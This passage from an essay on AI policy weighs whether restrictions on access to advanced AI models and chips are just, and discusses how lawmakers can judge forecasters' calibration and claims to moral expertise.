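5. A government may impose this loss on people who did nothing to create the danger, including people outside its borders. *(Moral)*
6. The restriction gives the people it excludes whatever say and compensation they are owed. *(Moral)*
7. The restriction violates nobody's right to do research or to trade. *(Moral)*
8. A restriction that meets all these conditions is just. *(Moral)*

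Therefore, the restriction is just.

The labels oversimplify slightly. Defining "catastrophe" takes moral judgement, as it did for the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed. Premise 6 is partly factual, since anyone can look up what say or compensation a law provides. But the legislator can still use the labels to see that her misuse adviser can tell her a lot about the first three premises and has no special standing on the other five.

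### What the evidence says about the factual premises

The June order shows how a restriction can fail on the facts alone. When Anthropic gave other models the tasks in the Amazon report, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to another model, and the order did almost nothing to prevent that kind of misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also described Mythos as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so if someone found a bypass that exposed those abilities, the same defence would not work and premise 2 would be much stronger.

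It is harder to say how long restrictions delay rivals. *Silicon Borders*, a Cairo Review essay on the global justice of AI infrastructure, notes that Nvidia designed a chip to comply with the controls on China, and that the controls encourage China to develop its own. In *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, Jamison (2026) points to a Chinese model from June 2026 that may match Mythos on cybersecurity and was reportedly trained on Chinese chips. This is only limited evidence that the controls don't work, because without them China might have had such a model sooner. Slowing a single company seems to achieve little. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median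 of two to three days.

The chip rule's exemption for small orders would have protected most universities and hospitals from losing benefits. The White House expected the exemption to cover the overwhelming majority of orders. The main losers would have been countries that had planned large data centres. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* lists among them India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on track to have the world's third-largest data centre capacity by 2026.

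Premises 2 and 3 also depend on each other. Jamison argues that if American companies cannot sell to foreign customers, those customers will buy from competitors. If the competitors' products are just as good, the restriction does the customers little harm, but it also does little to stop an attacker among them. The restriction protects people only when the excluded customers have no good substitute, which is also when honest users lose the most. So anyone who defends a restriction as effective can't easily claim that it does almost no harm to honest users. This is less of a problem if the dangerous capability can be separated from the useful ones. Anthropic tried to do this with Fable, and the improved filter it trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers.

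### Preventing catastrophe

People who support restrictions think first of the victims of an attack. They believe a government's most basic duty is to protect people from being killed, and that it doesn't have to wait for proof that a particular buyer is dangerous. Nobody expects a government to sell plutonium to everyone who has no criminal record. The director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons on the same day the government lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos.

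Supporters can add that a restriction protects even the people it excludes, since a pandemic that began with a model's help would not stop at a border. They can also argue that a needless restriction is easier to reverse than a dangerous release, because a clinic can still get the model two years late, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Even The Cairo Review, which is mostly critical of restrictions, sets out another argument for them. If the US stays a few years ahead of its rivals, its developers have time to make their systems safe, but if the race gets closer, they will concentrate on short-term gains in capability.

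This argument is strong when the danger is great and the delay is short. But the two mistakes differ less than they seem to, because a patient who dies while the clinic is waiting never gets the benefit. We have to weigh the deaths from one mistake against the deaths from the other, and people who agree on the numbers can weigh them differently.

Suppose everyone accepts that a restriction would prevent attacks that would otherwise kill 20,000 people on average, half of them in the country that imposes it. It would also slow down medicine and farming abroad, at a cost of 15,000 lives. (I.e. these are invented figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.)

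| How lives count | Lives saved, weighted | Lives lost, weighted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 20,000 | 15,000 | Restrict |
| Deaths the government causes count double | 20,000 | 30,000 | Don't restrict |
| Citizens count double | 30,000 | 15,000 | Restrict |
| Both adjustments | 30,000 | 30,000 | Undecided |

The second row reflects the common belief that it takes a better reason to cause a death than to let one happen. People disagree about whether a restriction causes deaths in this sense. A country that declines to give its chips away merely fails to help. An export control looks more like doing harm, because the government stops a willing American company from selling chips to a foreign hospital that wants to buy them. Defenders of the control would answer that nobody is entitled to buy something so dangerous, so the hospital loses nothing it had a right to.

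The question in the third row is whether a state may favour its own people. Most of us think it may in some ways, for instance by spending more on its own schools than on foreign ones. Citizens pay its taxes, obey its laws and elect its leaders. However, although a parent may buy her own child a coat, she may not take another child's. If export controls are like buying a coat, favouring citizens is fairly easy to defend, but if they are like taking one, the government needs a much stronger justification, such as preventing a catastrophe that would also kill many foreigners.

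Counting future people can change the result more than either adjustment. If a pause on superintelligence lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten thousand, it would save 800,000 lives on average, counting only the 8 billion or so people alive now. Counting a trillion people who might live later adds about 100 million more, and hardly any loss from a pause of a few years could outweigh that. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never existing will accept only the first figure. Counting future people also doesn't always favour restriction, since a government that misused its control of AI might stay in power for a very long time.

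### A fair share of the benefits

Critics who start from global justice ask whom the restrictions harm. An essay in the Cairo Review applies three philosophers' theories to AI. Aaron James thinks that trade must offer fair gains to all participants, so strict patent and copyright rules can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones. Controls aimed at China might be unfair in the same way if they also hold back countries that were already behind. Laura Valentini argues that the global economy coerces people, and that at some point this coercion fails to respect them equally because nobody could justify the arrangement to everyone who lives under it. Charles Beitz holds that countries that depend on each other economically must share essential resources fairly. The essay suggests that computing power and AI models are becoming such resources, like energy or water.

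None of these theories forbids restrictions outright. A government could try to justify one to a Malaysian engineer by saying, "This makes it less likely that you and your family will die in a pandemic." That would be a respectable reason if it were true and were the government's actual reason. But the chip rule had other purposes. The White House wanted to make sure that the world's AI "runs on American rails", and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spoke in an announcement from BIS of a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". It is much harder to justify the engineer's loss to her by saying that it helps American companies stay ahead of hers. The legislator could ask whether the bill's supporters would still want it if it prevented just as many attacks but gave American firms no advantage.

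The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges a policy by what people are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or getting an education. In Nussbaum's version, justice requires that everyone reach a threshold level of the central human capabilities. Sahebi and Formosa, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (2025), use the approach to assess AI in low- and middle-income countries. They argue that, globally, AI makes it harder for people to reach the threshold, partly because its supply chain relies on destructive mining and on badly paid, sometimes traumatic work.

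This could support either side. If AI mostly harms poorer countries, slowing it down might help them. But restricting access wouldn't close the mines, and could leave those countries with the harms of making AI and fewer of the benefits of using it. The approach does at least help separate serious losses from minor ones. Denying a rural clinic a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis may keep people below the threshold, whereas denying a property company its tenth data centre probably does not. By that standard, the exemption for small orders removed much of the injustice from the chip rule, although a country may need large data centres of its own before it can build tools in its own languages.

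The Cairo Review also objects to "balancing" justice against security at all, because some claims of justice may be too strict to weigh against anything. Someone who believes this rejects premise 4 because it addresses the wrong question. The view is coherent, but its defenders have to say what should happen when the people whose lives are at risk have equally strict claims to protection.

### A say in the decision

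Defenders of the excluded countries would object even to a fair quota if Washington had set it alone. In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the law student Shivam Kumar complains that countries in the middle group had no forum in which to challenge their classification, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Kumar cites the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter and the UN's 1986 declaration of a right to development, and argues that a country that cannot get the computing power it needs does not really decide its own economic future.

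Parts of the essay read as if the US had enforced the quotas, which it never did. The complaint about procedure still holds, because the US wrote the rule, abandoned it and then imposed new licences on five countries, all without their consent. The essay compares the three groups to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also divides countries by whether they are trusted with a technology. That comparison makes the chip rule look worse, because states joined the treaty by choice, and those that gave up nuclear weapons were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return.

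Supporters of restrictions have a good reply. If people deserve a say because a decision affects them, then so do the possible victims of an attack, who also live all over the world. A decision to sell the chips would affect them just as much, and nobody proposes to ask them first. Waiting for every government to agree could also mean waiting until the danger has arrived. But this reply doesn't justify refusing to give reasons or hear appeals, since governments can do both without giving anyone a veto. The Völkerrechtsblog essay asks only for public criteria, a role for the affected states in setting them, and some kind of review. It acknowledges that the resulting system would still sort countries, and that powerful ones would have more influence over the criteria.

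Whether those excluded by the legislator's bill are owed compensation is a separate question. When a government quarantines a healthy traveller who might be carrying a disease, many people think it should pay for her hotel and lost wages, because she is accused of nothing and bears a cost for everyone else's safety. Small firms and foreign researchers could make the same argument about the bill. Opponents of compensation might reply that a business has no right to a particular supplier, and that governments often change the rules of trade without paying everyone who loses by it.

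### The freedom to research and trade

Defenders of liberty hold that people may study, build and sell what they like unless someone can show a good reason to stop them. They object that a restriction burdens thousands of honest people because of what a few criminals might do. The June order is especially open to this objection. By its terms, it cut off a Canadian engineer at Anthropic even if she had helped to build the model, while any American could have gone on using Fable. Nationality seems a poor guide to who is dangerous. The government might answer that it can't vet hundreds of millions of people, and that foreign agencies have more influence over their own citizens than over Americans.

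The ban on superintelligence would limit freedom further, because nobody could qualify for permission. If the list of "precursor" traits covers systems that people already use, as the title of Reason's article implies, the ban would also extend far beyond the danger it is meant to prevent. Better drafting of the bill could resolve that part of the objection.

The remaining disagreement is about how much risk to others a researcher may create. Hardly anyone thinks that freedom of inquiry includes growing smallpox at home. Jamison, who argues for open access, still accepts limits on AI with clear military uses and on sales to hostile governments. So the two sides mostly agree that liberty should be limited when it seriously endangers other people. They disagree about how likely and how bad the harm must be, and about who has to prove it. Many systems would be legal if the government had to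 prove them dangerous, but illegal if developers had to prove them safe.

### Concentrated power

Restrictions give power to whoever decides who gets access. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion piece on the June order, predicts that advanced AI will become "a controlled power regime" in the hands of a few states and the companies aligned with them. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". The Cairo Review warns that a government could use such powers for economic pressure or surveillance of its own citizens. It mentions reports that the US used Ukraine's dependence on the Starlink satellite network as leverage in negotiations.

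Supporters of restrictions worry about concentrated power too. They fear that a dictator, or a small group inside a company, could use very capable AI to take control of a country. Whether restricting AI would concentrate power more than leaving it alone is therefore partly a factual question, and the answer probably depends on the details. Anthropic objected to the June order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. When Amodei proposed such powers in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

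Another moral objection would hold even if officials never abused their power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A country whose hospitals run on a model that the US government can switch off is in a somewhat similar position, even if the two countries are friendly. Someone who thinks of freedom as not being interfered with will see no loss until the model is switched off. On Pettit's view, open access wouldn't fully solve the problem. Jamison wants American AI to spread so widely that "the world cannot live without it", which would leave other countries just as dependent.

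### What is still disputed when the facts are settled

Suppose now that everyone accepts the same answers to all the factual questions. The restriction would cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 10% to 5% and delay rivals by two years. Everyone knows exactly what the excluded countries would lose, no milder measure would work as well, and officials would never abuse their powers. This is the same-facts test applied to the whole argument. People could still disagree about the following:

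- How large a loss of ordinary benefits is worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe, and whether some claims of justice can be weighed at all.
- Whether a government that blocks a sale harms the buyer or merely fails to help, and how much that matters.
- How far a government may put its own citizens first when foreigners pay the price.
- Whether the worst-off countries' losses should count for more than equal losses to rich ones.
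- What the excluded are owed in the way of procedure. It could be a vote, a hearing, an explanation or nothing.
- Whether they are also owed compensation, and if so, whether it should come from the government or from the companies that keep their access.
- How much danger to others a person may create by doing research or selling its results, and who has to prove that the danger exists.
- Whether it is bad to depend on another country's permission even if it never says no.
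- How much weight to give people who have not been born, including those who will exist only if humanity survives.

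## How experts are calibrated on factual questions

The legislator has no settled list of facts and must rely on people like the misuse adviser, so she needs a way to judge how far to trust them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in this problem in the 1980s, when he noticed that eminent geopolitical analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes this disagreement as a puzzle about what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from nearly 300 experts and comparing them with what happened. On average, the experts did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

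### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if a share x of the claims they give probability x turn out to be true. People also use the word more loosely. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the "calibrated" terms that the UN's climate panel uses to express uncertainty. Each term stands for a range of probabilities, such as at least 66% for "likely". Readers can use these definitions to understand what the scientists mean, but not to check how often they have been right.

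A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Suppose one forecaster gives 50 events a probability of 80%, and 40 of them happen. She gives another 50 events a probability of 20%, and 10 of them happen. A second forecaster gives all 100 events a probability of 50%. Since 50 of the 100 events happened, both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the first distinguished the likely events from the unlikely ones.

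The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, separates the two. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. The first forecaster was off by 0.2 on 80 events and by 0.8 on 20, so her score is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100, or 0.16. The second was off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25.

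In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, we group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities were from the share of events that happened in each group, so, confusingly, a calibrated forecaster has a reliability of 0. Resolution measures how far those shares were from the overall share, and it is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the events. If a share b of them happened, it equals b × (1 − b), which is largest when half of them did.

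We can add a third forecaster who sorts the events exactly as the first does, but says 100% where the first says 80% and 0% where the first says 20%.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **80% or 20%** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| **Always 50%** | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **100% or 0%** | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The third forecaster is badly overconfident, since he was wrong 20 of the 100 times he was certain. He still does better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%, and anyone who knew his record could correct for his overconfidence.

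The uncertainty term is a reason not to compare scores from different sets of questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to a hundred events that almost never happen will score close to 0 without any skill. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report a Brier score of 0.101 for one language model in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, but that number means little unless we know how others did on the same questions.

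### Testing experts with seed questions

A government that needs an answer now can't wait years for its experts to build up a record, but it can test them with a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Suppose officials ask ten biologists how much a new model would help novices to grow a dangerous virus. An analyst also asks each biologist about ten other quantities whose true values the analyst knows, or soon will, but the biologists don't. One might be how many of 100 novices completed a certain laboratory step in an unpublished trial. Cooke calls these seed questions. Ethics has no agreed set of them.

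For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest number, a 5% chance that it is above the highest, and an even chance that it is above or below the middle one. The range from lowest to highest should therefore contain the truth about nine times in ten. If only four of one biologist's ten ranges contain it, the analyst can calculate that a calibrated expert would do that badly by chance about 1 time in 7,000, so this biologist is almost certainly overconfident.

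Cooke's calibration score is a probability of this sort, but it also takes the middle number into account. He multiplies it by a score for how informative the answers are, because otherwise an expert could do well by giving very wide ranges. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight, however eminent. The analyst then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

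Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the method on past studies by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and then checking the experts' combined answers to the rest. In most of the studies, this worked better than giving every expert equal weight. But the test covered only seed questions. The weights will help with the virus question only if people who are good at guessing the results of unpublished trials are also good at judging what a novice could do with a model nobody has tried.

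A record can also be used to correct experts' forecasts instead of weighting them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, found that its experts tended to be too pessimistic. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for this pessimism.

### Choosing between two experts

Suppose the legislator finds a second misuse adviser, who puts the chance of a serious attack at 1% instead of 10%. The legislator's threshold for supporting the bill is 5%, so her vote depends on which adviser she believes, and she knows too little about AI or weapons to judge for herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed this problem in 2001 and considered five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use.

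She could listen to the advisers argue. She won't be able to assess the technical claims, but she may notice that one of them answers every objection while the other changes the subject. However, being good at debate is only loosely connected with being right. She could also ask what other experts think, but Goldman warned that the number who agree may add little if they have all taken their view from the same person. She could check the advisers' credentials, but these are only as good as the judgement of whoever awards them. Finally, she could find out who pays each adviser. If the one who says 1% works for a developer of the restricted model, that is a reason to discount the figure, but it doesn't make 10% correct.

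According to Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Goldman thought track records were the most promising evidence of expertise. The legislator can use one without understanding how an adviser reasons. Goldman explained that a claim only experts can assess may later become one that anybody can check. The owner of a broken machine may not understand a repairman's diagnosis, but if the repairman acts on it and the machine works, the owner has evidence that he knew what he was talking about. Similarly, the legislator may not follow an adviser's account of why a model will be able to break into a test network next spring, but she can find out then whether it did.

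Nguyen extends the idea in two ways that help with AI. First, some tests don't require a forecast. Someone who claims to be good at throwing axes can throw one and hit the target, and an adviser who claims to know how to bypass a model's safeguards could do it in front of witnesses. Second, people can judge a whole field by its results. Few passengers could assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust the profession's own licences and peer review. The philosopher Philip Kitcher adds "indirect calibration", in which people trust one field because another field with visible results relies on it. Most of us can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and we can see that reactors work.

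None of this helps much if the results take a long time to appear. Nguyen mentions high finance, which is so hard for outsiders to check that it can seem sound until it collapses, as the mortgage market did in 2008.

### What calibration needs, and where AI policy falls short

Seed questions and track records work under four conditions: the answers become known, people without the expertise can recognise them, there are enough cases, and the test questions resemble the real ones. Weather forecasting meets all four. Anyone can see by the next evening whether it rained, forecasters make hundreds of forecasts a year, and forecasting next week's weather is much like forecasting last week's. Questions about AI policy are often factual but still fail at least one of these conditions.

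Some answers never become known because the policy changes what happens. The misuse adviser's 10% is the chance of an attack if the model stays unrestricted. If the bill passes and nobody attacks, the legislator can't tell whether the danger was serious, as the adviser thought, or never existed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes an attempt to study forecasts like this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. Nobody can replay the two years after the legislator's vote, but researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and watch what follows, as many times as they like. They hope to learn how much worse AI forecasters do on questions about cause and effect than on ordinary ones.

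Even when a forecasting question gets an answer, that answer may be an expert's verdict that outsiders can't check. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, forecasters predicted whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some respondents may have guessed too low partly because they expected OpenAI to play down such increases. So the question tested their views of the company's candour as well as of the danger. A similar question about AI persuasion had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

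The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) faced a related problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with skilled forecasters and members of the public. For some long-range questions, FRI needed answers it could eventually score, so it asked respondents to predict what the panel itself would later say, such as when more than half of the panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread another question of this sort as asking about AI progress. FRI corrected the wording in its report but said that its main findings stood. The blogger suggested asking people directly what they expect and using separate questions for scoring. That seems sensible,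 although the direct answers would then go unscored.

The number of cases matters most when the events are unlikely. Suppose the misuse adviser has given each of 20 different attacks a 10% chance, and none of them happened. A calibrated adviser would have a record like that 12% of the time. An adviser who says 10% when the true chance is 3% would have it 54% of the time. The record is therefore some evidence that the adviser exaggerates, but far from proof. Few people have made 20 comparable forecasts about AI attacks.

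Finally, the test questions may not be much like the ones that matter. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that the organisers of forecasting tournaments write questions with clear terms and measurable answers, while real decisions are messier. People who do well on one subject may also do badly on another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts, such as that text predictors would become chatbots and then agents, largely came true, but his political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Whether a novice will carry out an attack depends on people and institutions as well as on what the model can do, so success with technical forecasts is only partly relevant.

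### How well forecasters have predicted AI

Forecasts can be well calibrated under good conditions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The study found that the probabilities generally matched how often events happened across 12 subjects, but it also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

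AI has been unusually hard to predict. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Four of those 38 questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

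| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| **Score on MATH** (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| **Score on MMLU** (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| **Score on QuALITY** (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

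Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the four errors are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the table also doesn't show that domain experts are better forecasters in general. In climate technology, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but there it made them less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they were more optimistic about technology, and optimism happened to be right in that case.

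Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters, like Tetlock's experts, failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that trends would continue.

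Forecasters have made the same mistake about AI in other contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. This suggests that a record of past forecasts can help experts improve if they get answers quickly.

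The 421 people in the survey on 2025 came closer. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult maths problems, was 40%, and the best AI system scored 40.7%. They slightly overestimated AI performance on a coding test. They did worse on some questions closer to a policymaker's concerns. They expected AI systems to score 62% on a test of professional hacking tasks, but the best one scored 82%. They also expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The group was not typical, since half of them thought that machines would be able to do every job by 2030, yet they still underestimated some of the effects of AI progress.

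LEAP has been running since mid-2025, and most of its questions are still open. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of its forecasts with results so far. Todd, a panelist, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most other panelists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none.

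Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. This came 14 years before the deadline, though it doesn't strictly count against the 60% forecast, since the median expert already thought such a result more likely than not. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

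Any comparison made before the deadlines have passed will tend to show that people expected too little. A forecast that AI will score 32% by December is proven too low as soon as a system scores 40%, even in March, while a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until December. This bias can't explain the whole pattern, because forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the survey on 2025 also gave underestimates on questions whose deadlines had passed, and the gap on FrontierMath is very large.

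The panel has raised its forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports ratings on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had been further behind, so their larger increase is roughly what we would hope to see from people who learn from their mistakes. The median expert still expected artificial general intelligence, by the panel's demanding definition, to arrive only by 2050.

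The legislator could also ask an AI system for a forecast. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts were last collected in 2024. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a direct contest in which professional forecasters and the best AI systems also finished almost even. AI systems therefore make forecasts with a good general record much cheaper. But according to Alexander, AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too. Earlier in the summer, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026.

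### From short-range records to catastrophes

In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about catastrophe, so their accuracy so far is little guide to whose views to trust on whether AI will cause one. FRI divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the probability of various catastrophes by 2100. In the survey on 2025, people who expected machines to do every job by 2030 were about as accurate as people who thought it would take longer.

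So neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that their short-range record proves them right. The superforecasters' underestimates make it more likely that dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner than they thought, which is a reason to adjust that part of their risk estimate. The underestimates are much weaker evidence about whether anyone will use those capabilities to kill people, or whether defences will hold.

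Waiting to see what happens will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose the legislator thinks her two misuse advisers are equally likely to be right. One says there is a 10% chance of a serious attack within two years, and the other says 1%. Two years without an attack should raise her confidence in the second adviser only from 50% to about 52%, because the first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. If the chances stayed the same, it would take twenty years without an attack to raise her confidence to about 72%. A single attack in the first two years would make her about 91% confident in the first adviser, but she would learn this too late for the vote. For rarer disasters, such as those the Delphi panel tried to estimate, she may learn very little even from decades of waiting.

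A good record is most useful when the legislator can connect it to one part of the estimate. She could ask the first adviser to break the 10% into steps. Perhaps there is an 80% chance that the model can give serious help with an attack, a 50% chance that a dangerous group will get access and try, a 50% chance that the group will manage the steps the model can't help with, and a 50% chance that existing defences will fail. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them gives the overall chance of 10%.

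An adviser who has often been right about what new models can do deserves considerable trust on the 80% estimate, but that record gives her almost no evidence about the defences. If the chance that they fail is 5% instead of 50%, the overall chance falls to 1%, which is the second adviser's figure and well below her threshold. She would do better to find someone who has tested the defences than to ask which adviser has the better record on AI.

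## Whether moral judgement can be calibrated

A legislator can judge someone who tests network defences by whether the defences hold or fail. She has no such test for an ethicist, so she needs some other reason to think he is right more often than she is before she prefers his opinion to her own.

### The missing check

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, McGrath (2011) asked why deferring to someone about right and wrong seems odder than deferring to a physicist, if there are moral facts that some people are better placed to discover. One possible explanation is that we can't tell who those people are. Her argument for this, which she gave very plainly to Pierson and Gibert, goes roughly as follows:

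1. To treat someone as a moral expert, you need a reason to think that this person's moral judgement is more reliable than yours.
2. In other fields, an independent check can give you that reason. (This is a way of telling whether people were right that doesn't use the kind of judgement you are testing.)
3. In ethics, you can only compare a person's answers with your own moral judgements.
4. That comparison is not an independent check.

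Therefore, it is much harder to justify treating anyone as a moral expert than as an expert on most other subjects.

Her examples of independent checks come from everyday life. If a weather app predicts rain in the next half hour, you can go outside and see. Cobblers may have different theories of shoemaking, but their customers can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. People with no sense of direction can still notice which of their friends gets lost. But Peter Singer is a utilitarian, who thinks that what ultimately matters is welfare and suffering, while Christine Korsgaard is a Kantian, who thinks there are things we may not do to people even for a better outcome. When they disagree, we have no similar way to check who is right.

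McGrath says morality differs from other fields only in degree here, since people do have some evidence about who the moral experts are. The missing check also gives the legislator no special reason to trust her own judgement. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, worries that if McGrath is right, he cannot consider his own moral judgement more credible than that of the many people who think he is mistaken.

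### Recognising an expert without being one

Cholbi (2007) gives a more pessimistic version of the argument in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem*. He argues that moral experts don't need other people's moral expertise, and that the people who do need an expert can't recognise one. Asking a supposed expert for reasons doesn't help, because telling good moral reasons from bad ones takes moral discernment. If this is right, nobody can make use of moral experts, even if they exist.

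Nguyen replies that Cholbi has divided people into complete novices and complete experts, when nearly everyone is somewhere in between. He imagines a friend whose considered judgements almost always match his own, but who takes only moments to reach conclusions that take him a month. If he must decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism, he has good reason to do as she says. He also imagines knowing that he tends to miss racial insensitivity. He can't check another friend's judgement on that subject, but he can check it on others, and if the friend is clear-sighted there, Nguyen has some reason to trust him about whether a Halloween costume is racially insensitive. Similarly, the legislator might trust a colleague's judgement on AI if that colleague has been sensible about fairness in taxation and housing.

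These are good replies to Cholbi, but they all rely on the person's own moral judgement being fairly sound to begin with. Nguyen accepts this. He calls a field a cognitive island if only people with expertise in it can recognise expertise in it. This happens when outsiders have no test of their own for the field's results and no other field with such a test relies on it. He thinks morality is one of the most likely examples. On an island, people with decent judgement can use it to find advisers with better judgement, but people with bad judgement will pick worse advisers, as when a member of the Ku Klux Klan looks for moral guidance and finds a worse racist. This can happen even to diligent and honest people, because each person picks the advisers who seem wisest to him, and their approval then makes him more confident in the judgement he used to pick them.

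Even if the legislator finds a real expert, she may be unable to prove it to her opponents. According to Nguyen, McGrath points out that there is no moral equivalent of an eye exam to show everyone whose moral vision is defective. He concludes that there can be no universally accepted licence for moral experts as long as people disagree substantially about morality, since conservatives and progressives would license different people.

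### What agreement is worth

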